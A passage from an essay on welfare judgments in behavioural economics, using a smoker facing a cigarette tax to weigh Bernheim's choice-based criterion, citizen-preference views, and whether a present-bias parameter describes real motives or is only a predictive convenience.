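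In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the economist Douglas Bernheim remarks that work on welfare in behavioural economics can look like a free-for-all. He proposes a criterion that takes no side, based directly on choices, with no assumptions about the aims behind them. In one version, an option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when she could have the first. On Monday the smoker chooses abstaining and on Tuesday she chooses smoking, so we can't tell from this criterion whether a tax of 1.5 helps her. A tax of 1 does make her worse off by this criterion if nobody gives her the money back, because she would go on smoking and have less to spend.

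Infante and colleagues would put the question to the smoker as a citizen. They suggest thinking of public officials as working for the people they govern, who may know that their choices vary with circumstances and still want officials to respect those choices. The smoker might vote for the tax, or she might prefer cheap cigarettes and the chance to resist them. If Chater is right, her vote won't reveal what she wanted all along, though it may become a precedent for her later choices. A follower of Dennett and Ross could say that her resolutions and her lapses are both real patterns, but would still have to decide which pattern a government should serve.

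A β of 0.6 is a useful simplification if it helps an economist predict how many people will quit smoking when the price rises. The economist can use it as a convenience, as Infante and colleagues recommend, without believing that anyone's brain contains such a number.

The theorist can't say whether the tax helps or harms her without assuming something about which of her choices, feelings or statements show what is good for her, since the sales figures fit both +2 and −1.2. But the assumption doesn't have to be simple. He could give her forty motives with shifting weights, and he would still have to say which weights count. He might choose a short list because he has limited data and has to explain his advice to a minister, but neither reason is evidence that her motives are simple.

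Neither the simplification's usefulness nor the theorist's need for it is evidence that it is true. In the model with a β of 0.6, she lapses because abstaining is immediately uncomfortable. If she smokes two cigarettes a day instead of ten while her colleague is on holiday, that explanation is probably wrong, however well the model predicted sales. She may have been going outside for his company. A tax that keeps her at her desk could then be good for her lungs but also take away ten minutes a day with a friend, a loss the table doesn't include.
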